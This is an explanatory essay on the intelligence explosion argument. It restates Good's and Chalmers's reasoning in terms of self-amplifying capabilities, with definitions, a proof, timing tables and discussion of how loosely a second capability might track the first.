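# Self-amplifying capabilities and the generalised singularity argument

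## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and why restate it without intelligence?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, the new machines do likewise, and the results soon far exceed any human mind. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave its best-known argument in 1965. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. In the same paper he restated it without intelligence. The restated version concerns any ability that makes a system better at building further systems with that ability, together with whatever other abilities grow alongside it.

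### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

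The idea was a few years old by then. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the same mechanism in a text Good wrote in 1959. He also lists as a forerunner Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out a step that Good left implicit. Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than any human, and that more intelligent designers can design more intelligent machines. The machine can then design something more intelligent than the best that people can design. People designed the machine itself, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If each machine uses this ability, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

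Good's argument does not depend on computers getting faster. Chalmers separates it from an argument for a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so speed would become infinite after four years if physical limits didn't stop the process first. Either explosion could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other if they happened together. The word "singularity", which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983, has several senses in this literature, and Chalmers uses it only for Good's mechanism.

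### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human lies beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
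3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time frames are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which made Chalmers much more cautious than most people then writing on the subject. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The argument depends little on these dates, since people who expect AI within five years and people who expect it in a hundred and fifty can all accept every premise.

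"Absent defeaters" matters more. A defeater is anything that keeps systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples might include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a lack of interest in doing it. Chalmers deliberately defines the term this narrowly. If "defeater" meant anything that would prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be close to trivial, because it would say only that the explosion will happen unless something stops it. If machines turn out to lack the capacity to design better machines, one of the premises is false, but that incapacity doesn't count as a defeater.

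Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The second premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence all the time but is not obviously extendible. Computer programs and learning algorithms are more clearly extendible, because engineers nearly always find ways to improve them after the first version works.

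The third premise is Good's own step, and it needs more than a machine that can design a better machine, because the improvements may shrink too quickly to produce an explosion. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than the machine that designed it. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. Now suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

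The two cases differ in whether they assume what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is more intelligent than its maker by some ratio, the best machine it can design must exceed the best its maker could design by at least that ratio. Under this thesis, the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next, and they eventually add up to AI++. Without it, the gains may shrink to nothing, or greater intelligence may have little to do with skill at design, so the third premise loses its support. The thesis only has to hold along one line of machines, each designed by the one before, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

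Chalmers called this the most crucial assumption in the argument. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he responded to 26 commentaries on his paper and wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He also said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis.

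### Why intelligence looked like the weak point

Much of the resistance has been to the argument's more basic assumptions about intelligence. Labels such as AI+ make sense only if intelligence exists and its amount can be compared between any two systems, including a person and a data centre. The conclusion is interesting only if intelligence goes along with abilities that people care about, such as doing science or winning wars. Chalmers at first assumed a measure that assigns an intelligence value to every system, then listed three doubts about doing so.

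One objection to the intelligence explosion argument is that no single property deserves to be called intelligence. Many researchers on human intelligence accept a general factor, *g*, that correlates with many different mental abilities. Others regard *g* as a statistical artefact, or hold that there are many ways to evaluate a thinker, none of which has a special claim to measure intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the popular version of this objection on his site The Technium in 2017, arguing that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension.

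In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) consider dividing all cognitive work into types of task, giving each type a weight, scoring a system on every type and combining the scores into one number. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one set of weights and a very different number under another set that is about as plausible, and no fact about the world settles which set to use. They conclude that, because an exponential curve of intelligence over time needs amounts of intelligence on its vertical axis, intelligence cannot be what is growing exponentially if systems cannot be ranked from less to more intelligent.

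The second doubt is that a notion of intelligence that works for humans may not extend to other systems, and a critic could raise it even after accepting all the psychology of *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but few people would take this to settle whether those models have human-level general intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related complaint in his commentary on Chalmers's paper, arguing that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion along it would matter enormously. This seems a fair answer to the charge of bias, but a weaker one to the doubt whether any such measure gives sensible values for machines built very differently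 from people.

The remaining doubt is whether more intelligent machines would also be better at other things. Among humans, a high score on the right test may correlate with a range of other abilities, but the same need not be true of machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to show "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with occasional errors that hardly any person would make. If they are right, machines' intelligence scores could rise for many generations while their ability to do chemistry or judge character stayed the same, in which case the explosion would be real but might not matter very much. Chalmers himself expected that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with the ability to calculate and rather poorly with wisdom.

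These doubts apply to the argument in its usual form. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad, one of the argument's leading critics, takes the growing quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents, and describes this as perhaps the best-known version. But the doubts don't affect Good's mechanism. Someone who thinks "intelligence" names nothing in particular can still believe that some machine will be better than people at designing machines, and that the machines it designs will be better at it still. This worry (or hope) is about one ability, and we can state it without deciding what intelligence is.

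### The claim without intelligence

Intelligence has two roles in Good's argument. It makes machines better at designing machines, and people have reason to care about its growth. Chalmers assigns these roles to two abilities, *G* and *H*, which may be different. He calls such an ability a "cognitive capacity" and others call it a "capability", but both terms mean a specific ability on which systems can be compared. The generalised claim is that if systems with more of a capability *G* can build systems with proportionately more *G* in turn, and if people can build a system with more *G* than they have themselves, then *G* will explode, absent defeaters. Any capability *H* that rises with *G* will then explode too.

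A capability that increases itself in the way the first sentence describes is self-amplifying. It drives the process, while *H* only has to increase along with it. Most of the things people hope for or fear from advanced AI, such as cures, weapons or lasting peace, plausibly fall under *H*. Being good at making peace, for example, does not obviously help anyone build better peacemakers.

Chalmers's example used programming ability as *G* and some specific reasoning ability as *H*. He thought it "not unreasonable" that people could create systems better at programming than themselves, that those systems could create even better programmers, and that various kinds of reasoning would improve along with programming ability.

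A more recent example fits current technology better. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe the language of intelligence as "eliminable" from the whole discussion. They take *G* to be the capability to design and train deep-learning systems, which are many-layered networks of adjustable connections that learn from data, and *H* to be the capability to do scientific research. If *G* is self-amplifying and *H* increases with it, there is an argument like Good's for expecting both to explode once AI matches humans at designing and training such systems. The change from programming makes sense given Chalmers's own views. In 2010 he doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing the program directly, and he thought machine learning was a real possibility.

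The example also shows how restating the argument changes the three doubts. It requires comparing only how well systems design and train deep-learning systems, where one can at least look at what each produces, rather than ranking a chess program, a dolphin and a physicist on one scale. The worry about correlations remains, but it is now the open question of whether getting better at building neural networks also makes a system, or its successors, better at science. Chalmers found an explosion in scientific ability easier to believe in than an explosion in happiness, though he considered neither obvious.

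On John Danaher's reading in *The Singularity* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012), the whole dispute over general intelligence is a red herring, and all that matters is whether people can create machines with some self-amplifying capacity that correlates with capacities of practical importance. That may be too quick, since philosophers can still ask whether the restated argument really does without intelligence or still relies on it implicitly. The restated argument also still needs the proportionality thesis, which becomes the claim that more skill at designing deep-learning systems brings proportionately more capacity to produce systems with that skill. This claim is easier to investigate than the original but no more obviously true. Bales and colleagues present their example as a conditional and do not argue that either half of its antecedent holds.

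## How does the argument run for any self-amplifying capability?

Bales and colleagues left open whether skill at designing and training deep-learning systems is self-amplifying. Chalmers's 2010 paper defines that term precisely, and under its definitions a proof of a few lines shows that any self-amplifying capability will explode, absent defeaters. The proof is valid, so anyone who doubts the explosion has to doubt a premise, and the premises may claim more than the argument needs.

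### The definitions

Chalmers defines a parameter as any function that assigns a positive real number to each cognitive system. A parameter measures a capability if it assigns one system a higher number than another exactly when the first has more of that capability. This condition fixes only the order of the numbers, but the proof below also uses their ratios. *G* stands for any driving capability and for the parameter that measures it.

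For any parameter *G*, a second parameter *G′(x)* is the highest *G* of any system that *x* could create. For example, if *G* is skill at designing and training deep-learning systems, a model with a *G* of 100 that could build a system with a *G* of at most 130 has a *G′* of 130.

*G* and *G′* are easy to confuse in this example because *G* is already an ability to create things. But a system that designs superb networks for reading medical scans and translating Finnish, and mediocre networks for designing other networks, could have a high *G* and a low *G′*. Whether the two rise together is an empirical question that the definitions don't settle.

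The next definition specifies how *G* and *G′* must rise together. *G* strictly tracks *G′* if, whenever system *a* has more *G* than system *b*, *G′(a)*/*G′(b)* is at least as large as *G(a)*/*G(b)*. So if *a* is 1.5 times as good a designer as *b*, the best designer that *a* can create must be at least 1.5 times as good as the best that *b* can create. This is the proportionality thesis with *G* in place of intelligence.

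Strict tracking across every possible system would be an enormous claim. Chalmers asks for it only "downstream" from some starting system *x*, which means among the systems that one can reach from *x* by a chain in which each system creates the next and *G* rises at every link. He then calls *G* self-amplifying relative to *x* if two conditions hold:

- *G′(x) > G(x)*, so that *x* can create a system with more *G* than its own. Call this the takeoff condition.
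- *G* strictly tracks *G′* in systems downstream from *x*.

The main premise of the generalised argument is that some *G* is self-amplifying relative to us. Another premise links *G* to a capability *H* that people care about, but showing that *G* explodes does not require that premise.

### The proof

Let *x₀* be us, and let *x₁*, *x₂* and so on be the systems in the chain.

1. We can create a system *x₁* with more *G* than we have. This is the takeoff condition. Let δ be the ratio *G(x₁)/G(x₀)*, which is greater than 1.
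2. The best system that *x₁* can create is at least δ times as good as the best that we can create: *G′(x₁) ≥ δG′(x₀)*. This follows from strict tracking, because *x₁* has δ times our *G*.
3. The best that we can create is at least as good as *x₁*, since we created *x₁*: *G′(x₀) ≥ G(x₁)*. This follows from the definition of *G′*.
4. Putting the last two lines together, *G′(x₁) ≥ δG(x₁)*. So *x₁* can create a system with at least δ times its own *G*.
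5. Absent defeaters, *x₁* uses this capacity and creates such a system, *x₂*.
6. Now *x₂* has at least δ times the *G* of *x₁*, so steps 2 to 5 apply again with *x₁* and *x₂* in place of *x₀* and *x₁*, and then again for every later pair.

After *n* generations, *G(xₙ)* is therefore at least δⁿ times *G(x₀)*. Since δ is greater than 1, *G(xₙ)* eventually exceeds any given level.

Chalmers's own version is shorter and leaves step 3 implicit. It also has to stipulate that we count as downstream from ourselves, because step 2 compares us with *x₁* and the definition guarantees strict tracking only among systems downstream from us. This seems harmless here, but it causes some problems below.

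The AI researcher Drew McDermott, commenting on the 2010 paper, called the original argument unsound because a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that he had defined each system in the series as exceeding its creator by at least a fixed amount δ, so the increases couldn't shrink in that way. In the general version, the fixed ratio comes from strict tracking instead. McDermott's objection is a good reason to doubt that strict tracking holds, but it doesn't show a mistake in the reasoning.

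### Why the definition has two parts

Both conditions concern the ratio *G′(x)/G(x)*, which is the factor by which a system can outdo itself. The takeoff condition requires this ratio to be above 1 at the start. Strict tracking implies that the ratio never falls as *G* rises. Together, they imply that every system in the chain can outdo itself by at least as large a factor as we can.

Strict tracking can hold even when the takeoff condition fails. Suppose the best system that any system can create has 90% of its creator's *G*. A designer with twice the *G* can still make successors with twice the *G*, so the proportionality is perfect. But each generation has less *G* than the one before, so the chain of improvements never starts.

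The takeoff condition can hold while strict tracking fails, as in the case where the gains run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, levelling off at a total of about 21%. Every system in this chain, including us, can create a better one, so the takeoff condition holds throughout. Strict tracking fails at the first comparison, because *x₁* has 1.1 times our *G* but the best system it can create is only 1.05 times as good as the best we can create.

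In his reply, Chalmers retells an example from a schoolteacher who attended one of his talks. A superteacher is a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Almost nobody expects one. Chalmers questions takeoff because he thinks it far from clear that we can train a superteacher at all. He also questions strict tracking because he thinks it far from clear that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He suspects that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns in any case. Anyone who thinks AI design is different has to explain why on both points.

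### Generations and years

The proof is stated in generations and doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Chalmers acknowledges this. In his step-by-step version of the argument about intelligence, he drops the words "soon after" from the conclusion, then restores them by adding the premise that systems above human level will run on much faster hardware than ours.

If each generation takes a year and raises *G* by 10% (δ = 1.1), a hundredfold rise in *G* takes 49 years. But better designers might also work faster. Suppose the time a system takes to create its successor is inversely proportional to its *G*. We take a year to create *x₁*, which takes about eleven months to create *x₂*, which takes about ten months to create *x₃*. The total time in years is 1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² and so on, a geometric series that adds up to 11. Any number of generations then fits within 11 years.

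Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion is the same kind of sum, with each term half the one before. Chalmers combines it with an intelligence explosion by supposing that a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then pass within four calendar years, if physics allowed it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on the forms such growth could take, gives the condition for this sort of blow-up. A capability passes every finite level by some finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains per generation add up without limit. If generations have a fixed length, no rate of improvement per generation is enough, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Shorter and shorter generations aren't always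 enough either. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of a year, the total time still grows without limit, though very slowly.

The paper argues that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but improving how the model itself is trained takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes a system better at AI research, so they would probably run out if nothing else changed. If generation times fall to a fixed minimum and each generation still brings a proportional gain, growth becomes an ordinary exponential.

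The table shows the δ = 1.1 example under several assumptions about generation length. Our own *G* is 1, and the last four columns give the years elapsed.

| Generations completed | *G* | One year each | Length shrinks as *G* rises | The same, but never under a month | *n*th takes 1/*n* of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 25 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
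| 49 | 107 | 49 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 100 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 5.2 |

Only the column that converges on 11 years contains a true mathematical singularity, but the column on the far right reaches a hundredfold rise in less than half the time, even though its total has no finite limit. A one-month minimum per generation rules out the singularity but delays the hundredfold rise by only about a year. The time until *G* is a hundred times ours therefore depends much more on the length of the first few dozen generations than on whether growth is strictly singular.

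Mathematical models of AI research point to the same dependence. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that more research effort speeds up a self-amplifying process only up to a point, after which the length of the development cycle limits its speed. Bales and colleagues also point out that turning a 10% improvement in AI systems into a 10% improvement in their ability to design AI systems could take years of unreliable trial and error. Such delays are compatible with proportionality, but they could stretch an explosion over centuries.

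### How much weaker can the premises be?

Strict tracking is a strong claim, and it would be surprising if it held indefinitely, so Chalmers allows it to stop. If a hundredfold rise in *G* is enough, *G* only has to be self-amplifying for log_δ 100 generations, rounded up. This relaxes the strict-tracking condition without changing takeoff.

How much it helps depends on δ. If we can create a system with twice our *G*, strict tracking has to last for 7 generations. If the first system has only 50% more *G* than we do, it has to last for 12. If the first improvement is only 1%, it has to last for 463, so anyone who makes the argument while expecting a small first improvement has to assume a very long run of proportionality. An upper limit on *G* is not an objection if it is high enough.

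Strict tracking can also fail for many kinds of system, as long as it holds within one type, which Chalmers labels φ. *G′* then has to mean the best φ-system that a system can create, since a brilliant successor of some other type might be unable to continue the sequence. With this restriction, the stipulation that we are downstream from ourselves starts to matter. If φ is the class of deep-learning systems, we aren't in it, so strict tracking within φ doesn't let us compare ourselves with *x₁*. We can no longer follow Good in inferring that the machine can outdo itself because we designed it. The restriction is still useful, but we have to show separately that the first system in the class can create a better system of the same class. The proof then runs as before. Chalmers does include this requirement in an earlier statement of the restriction, where he requires that a system with φ can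 always produce a better one with φ.

*G* could grow without limit even if strict tracking failed everywhere. Suppose each generation adds 0.1 to *G*, starting from our value of 1. The ratio *G′/G* falls towards 1, so proportionality fails at every step, yet *G* eventually passes any level and reaches 100 after 990 generations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* requires that the gains add up without limit, and these do. Gains of 0.1/*n* at the *n*th generation (0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on) would too, but the number of generations needed to reach 100 would then have 430 digits. The conclusion that *G* will become arbitrarily high is therefore of little use without a bound on the number of generations, which strict tracking supplies.

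Another of Chalmers's weakenings drops the requirement that *G* amplify itself unaided. Two capabilities may be jointly self-amplifying, meaning that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. He gives no example, but one can be constructed from skill at designing networks and skill at preparing the data that networks learn from. Suppose that people score 1 on both, and that a system's best successor scores, on either skill, 1.1 times the square root of the product of the system's two scores. If data skill stays at 1, design skill rises towards a limit of 1.21. If both skills rise together, each grows by 10% per generation indefinitely. Neither skill is self-amplifying alone, so the main premise is false of each, but the corresponding premise about the pair is true.

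Recent models of AI research give similar results. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, which compares how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. He shows that the number can be below 1 for every laboratory but above 1 for the laboratories taken together. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large there and another of the same size at its rival, which copies what it can. In either laboratory alone, the effect would fade from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36, but across both it grows from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a comparable conclusion for whole sectors of an economy, where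 progress in one kind of research raises productivity in the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth in their model becomes explosive when these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. Examining each capability or laboratory in isolation is therefore not enough to show that no explosion is coming.

The chain can also start with a system that has far less *G* than we have, provided it can create something slightly better than itself and strict tracking holds from there. The premise is about us only because *x₀* is us, and the definition works for any *x*. Starting lower relaxes the takeoff condition, because nobody has to build a system that surpasses people directly, but it makes the chain longer. If the first system has a tenth of our *G* and δ is 1.1, it takes 25 generations to overtake us and 73 to reach a hundred times our level. Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious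 that any such systems exist below human level. His best theoretical candidate is the "Gödel machine" of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Chalmers noted in 2012 that attempts to implement it lagged far behind the theory.

### What a system can create depends on more than the system

*G′(x)* is written as a function of the system *x* alone, but what a system can create also depends on how much computing power it has, what data it can train on and who is helping. For example, a gifted designer of neural networks can't create much with one laptop.

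In a footnote, Chalmers takes having a capacity to mean that a system will do the thing if it has enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry, and that resource limits could fall on either side of it. He adds that this won't matter much for his purposes, but it does affect what the premise claims. Suppose a shortage of chips stops the machines from improving. The premise is false if the shortage counts as a missing capacity, whereas if it counts as a circumstance, *G* may still be self-amplifying and the shortage is only a defeater. The machines behave the same way in both cases.

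One way to address this is to define *G′* for a fixed stock of resources, so that strict tracking compares what better and worse designers could create with the same computing power and data. This also prevents us from mistaking the effect of extra resources for self-amplification. If a laboratory doubles its computing power for every generation of models, and this alone makes each model 10% better at design than the last, *G* rises exactly as it does in the δ = 1.1 example, even if no model contributes anything to its successor. Burtsev notes more generally that extra computing power, money or staff can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

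Economists break the loop into separate links, which *G′* combines into one value. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acceleration is self-sustaining only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The numbers are the return to research, the response of total research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms. If AI that is 1% more capable adds only 0.5% to research effort, because people and computers supply the rest, the product of the other two numbers must be greater than 2.

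The other option is to count the resources as part of the system. Burtsev treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research operation, including its models, staff, computers and testing procedures. The first step of the proof already seems to need something like this, because the "we" who can create a system with more *G* than our own are an industry with thousands of engineers and enormous data centres. If *G(x₀)* were the skill of the best individual engineer and *G′(x₀)* the best that the industry can create, step 2 would require a machine 10% better than that engineer to create something 10% better than anything the industry can create, and there is no reason to expect that.

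The comparison has to use the same unit on both sides. It could be between a machine and an engineer with equal support, or between an industry with the new machines and the same industry without them. Bales and colleagues seem to have something like the industry-wide comparison in mind when they suggest that a more capable system might amplify design ability by giving human engineers ideas for a different, better system. On this reading, *x₁* and *x₂* are successive states of the industry, and *G* could be self-amplifying even if no single model could build its own successor.

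## When does a second capability grow along with the first?

So far the argument concludes only that *G* will become very high. If *G* is skill at designing and training deep-learning systems, this means there will one day be extraordinarily good designers of such systems. Most people would care about that only because of what else those designers, or the networks they build, could do. Chalmers's second premise links *G* to such a capability, *H*, but requires only a weak link. This makes the premise easier to believe, but it also allows an "explosion" in *H* to be very slow.

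### Loose tracking

In Chalmers's definition, *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H*, there is a level of *G* above which every system has more than that level of *H*. For example, if design skill loosely tracks research ability, there is a level of design skill above which every system has more than ten times the research ability of the best human scientist. That level might be a thousand times our own design skill, or a trillion times. Chalmers adds that the condition must hold "nonvacuously", so some systems must lie above the threshold. Otherwise any *G* with a maximum would loosely track everything, because a threshold set above the maximum would have no systems beyond it and so no counterexamples.

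The premise covers only systems downstream from us, and the proof for *H* is short:

1. Choose any target level *L* of *H*. Loose tracking supplies a threshold *T* such that every downstream system with *G* above *T* has *H* above *L*.
2. *G* is self-amplifying, so absent defeaters some system in the chain has *G* above *T*.
3. That system has *H* above *L*.

This holds for any target level, so *H* eventually passes every level. How long this takes depends on where *T* lies. In Chalmers's example, a 100-fold rise in *H* needs a 1,000-fold rise in *G*, so *G* must be self-amplifying for log_δ 1000 generations. If δ is 1.1, that takes 73 generations, whereas a 100-fold rise in *G* takes 49.

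*G* has to track *G′* strictly but *H* only loosely, because the next generation of designers is just as good if *H* fails to keep up with *G*. *H* could stay flat for forty generations, or fall for ten, without violating the definition, provided that for any given level, it eventually rises above that level and stays above it.

Some capabilities may need no second premise because they are themselves self-amplifying. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, commenting on the 2010 paper, feared that AI would leave out understanding. Chalmers replied that understanding could replace intelligence in the argument, since systems with greater understanding could create systems with greater understanding still. This requires understanding to obey the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers does not try to show. For capabilities that don't obey it, the argument has to rely on tracking.

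### How slowly can *H* rise?

Suppose *G* and *H* both start at 1, and *G* doubles every generation. The table shows how *H* changes under four relations between them.

| Generation | *G* | *H* = *G* | *H* = √*G* | *H* = 1 + log₂*G* | *H* = 10*G*/(*G* + 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 11.3 | 8 | 9.3 |
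| 14 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 128 | 15 | 9.99 |
| 99 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | just under 10 |
| Generations to a 100-fold rise in *H* | | 7 | 14 | 99 | never |
| Does *G* loosely track *H*? | | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the logarithmic relation, each doubling of *G* adds one unit to *H*. A hundredfold rise in *H* takes 99 generations, but *H* eventually passes every level, so loose tracking holds. It would still hold if *H* were 1 + log₂(1 + log₂*G*), though a hundredfold rise would then take about 6 × 10²⁹ generations. If *G* rises by 10% per generation instead of doubling, the waits of 7, 14 and 99 generations become 49, 97 and 720.

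The relation with a ceiling fails because no amount of *G* takes *H* to 10. It does meet Chalmers's informal description of loose tracking, since more *G* always brings a little more *H*. That description requires only that a large enough increase in *G* can always produce some small increase in *H*. It matches his formal definition only if the small increase has a fixed size.

The ceiling would also be hard to spot early on. From generation 2 to generation 6, the relation with a ceiling gives a higher *H* than either the square root or the logarithm, so an observer who saw only those generations might well pick it as the most promising of the three.

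Slow tracking also makes the argument depend more on its first premise. Strict tracking between *G* and *G′* needs to last only seven doublings for *G* to rise a hundredfold. Under the logarithmic relation, *G* must grow by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁹ before *H* rises a hundredfold. If self-amplification stops after twenty doublings, *G* ends at about a million. *H* then ends at about a million if it equals *G*, 1,024 if it is the square root of *G*, 21 if it is logarithmic, and just under 10 if it has the ceiling. Someone who expects *G* to level off can therefore accept that *G* loosely tracks *H* up to that point and still not expect *H* to grow much.

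Something like the logarithmic relation occurs in computing. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power applied grew exponentially while performance, on the field's usual measures, improved only linearly. This shows that a huge rise in one quantity can accompany a modest rise in another for a long time, but it doesn't show how *H* would respond to *G*, because computing power is not design skill.

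### Why correlation is not enough

Bales and colleagues summarise the two premises by saying that arguments like Good's are available for any capability that is self-amplifying or "correlated with a self-amplifying capability". Chalmers also speaks of correlation. The summary is right if "correlated" means that *G* loosely tracks *H*. In statistics, however, a correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together across a group of cases, and such a correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking.

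The usual correlation coefficient is 1 when the cases lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. For the six systems in generations 0 to 5, it is 0.93 for the table's relation with a ceiling and 0.91 for the logarithmic one, so the relation with a ceiling has the higher correlation even though it fails loose tracking. For all hundred systems in generations 0 to 99, the coefficient for the logarithmic relation is only 0.30, although loose tracking holds. A coefficient that uses only the rank order of the systems would be 1 for all four relations.

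A correlation also tolerates exceptions, whereas loose tracking must hold for every system above the threshold. Thorstad points out that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Intelligence and design ability can still be substantially correlated despite such people. But if there were systems like them at every level of intelligence, however high, intelligence would not loosely track design ability. This requirement is probably stricter than the argument needs, since it would be enough for *H* to rise along the chain of systems that actually get built.

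Capabilities may also be correlated across existing systems because they share a common cause, such as model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a general ability extracted from models' test scores may be little more than a proxy for model size. When he analysed results from a public leaderboard with a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, the dominant general factor disappeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes earlier work that also links many scores to scale. In that work, a few components explain much of the variation in scores and, within some model families, rise with the logarithm of training compute.

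If size makes models better at both AI design and science, the two skills will correlate even if neither improves the other. Improving design skill by means other than size might then not improve science. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a small-scale example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

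This is a particular problem for the generalised argument. A fair test of self-amplification compares designers who have the same computing power and data, which largely holds scale fixed. A correlation that exists because of scale is therefore little evidence of what happens to *H* in that comparison. If developers keep enlarging their models, *H* may well keep rising, but the enlargement would be the cause.

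Even a causal link may hold only within the observed range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes ordinary imperfect correlation, as between height and skill at basketball, from cases where strong optimisation pushes systems out of the range in which the correlation existed. Such a breakdown may not show up under weak optimisation. The argument concerns systems with at least a hundred times our *G*, far outside the observed range.

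A further problem arises if developers choose systems for their *G*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, which lists common causes and extreme values among the reasons. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse mathematically what happens when someone maximises a measure that equals the true goal plus some discrepancy. Here the measure can stand for *G* and the goal for *H*. They consider only cases in which the measure exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit.

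If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, then as the threshold rises, the correlation among the remaining cases falls to zero while the average value of the goal rises without limit. If the two are also independent and the goal has twice the variance, for example, the average goal comes close to two-thirds of the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. The correlation falls because the remaining cases all have nearly the same value on the measure, so the measure cannot predict most of the differences left in the goal. A vanishing correlation is therefore not always bad for *H*.

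In their other example, extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal. Cases then score very highly on the measure because of the discrepancy, and their average goal value falls towards zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that the correlation can turn negative among the top values when the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal. Neither paper models the development of AI, and it isn't clear which of these cases AI development would resemble. But the definition of the chain selects systems for their *G*, not their *H*.

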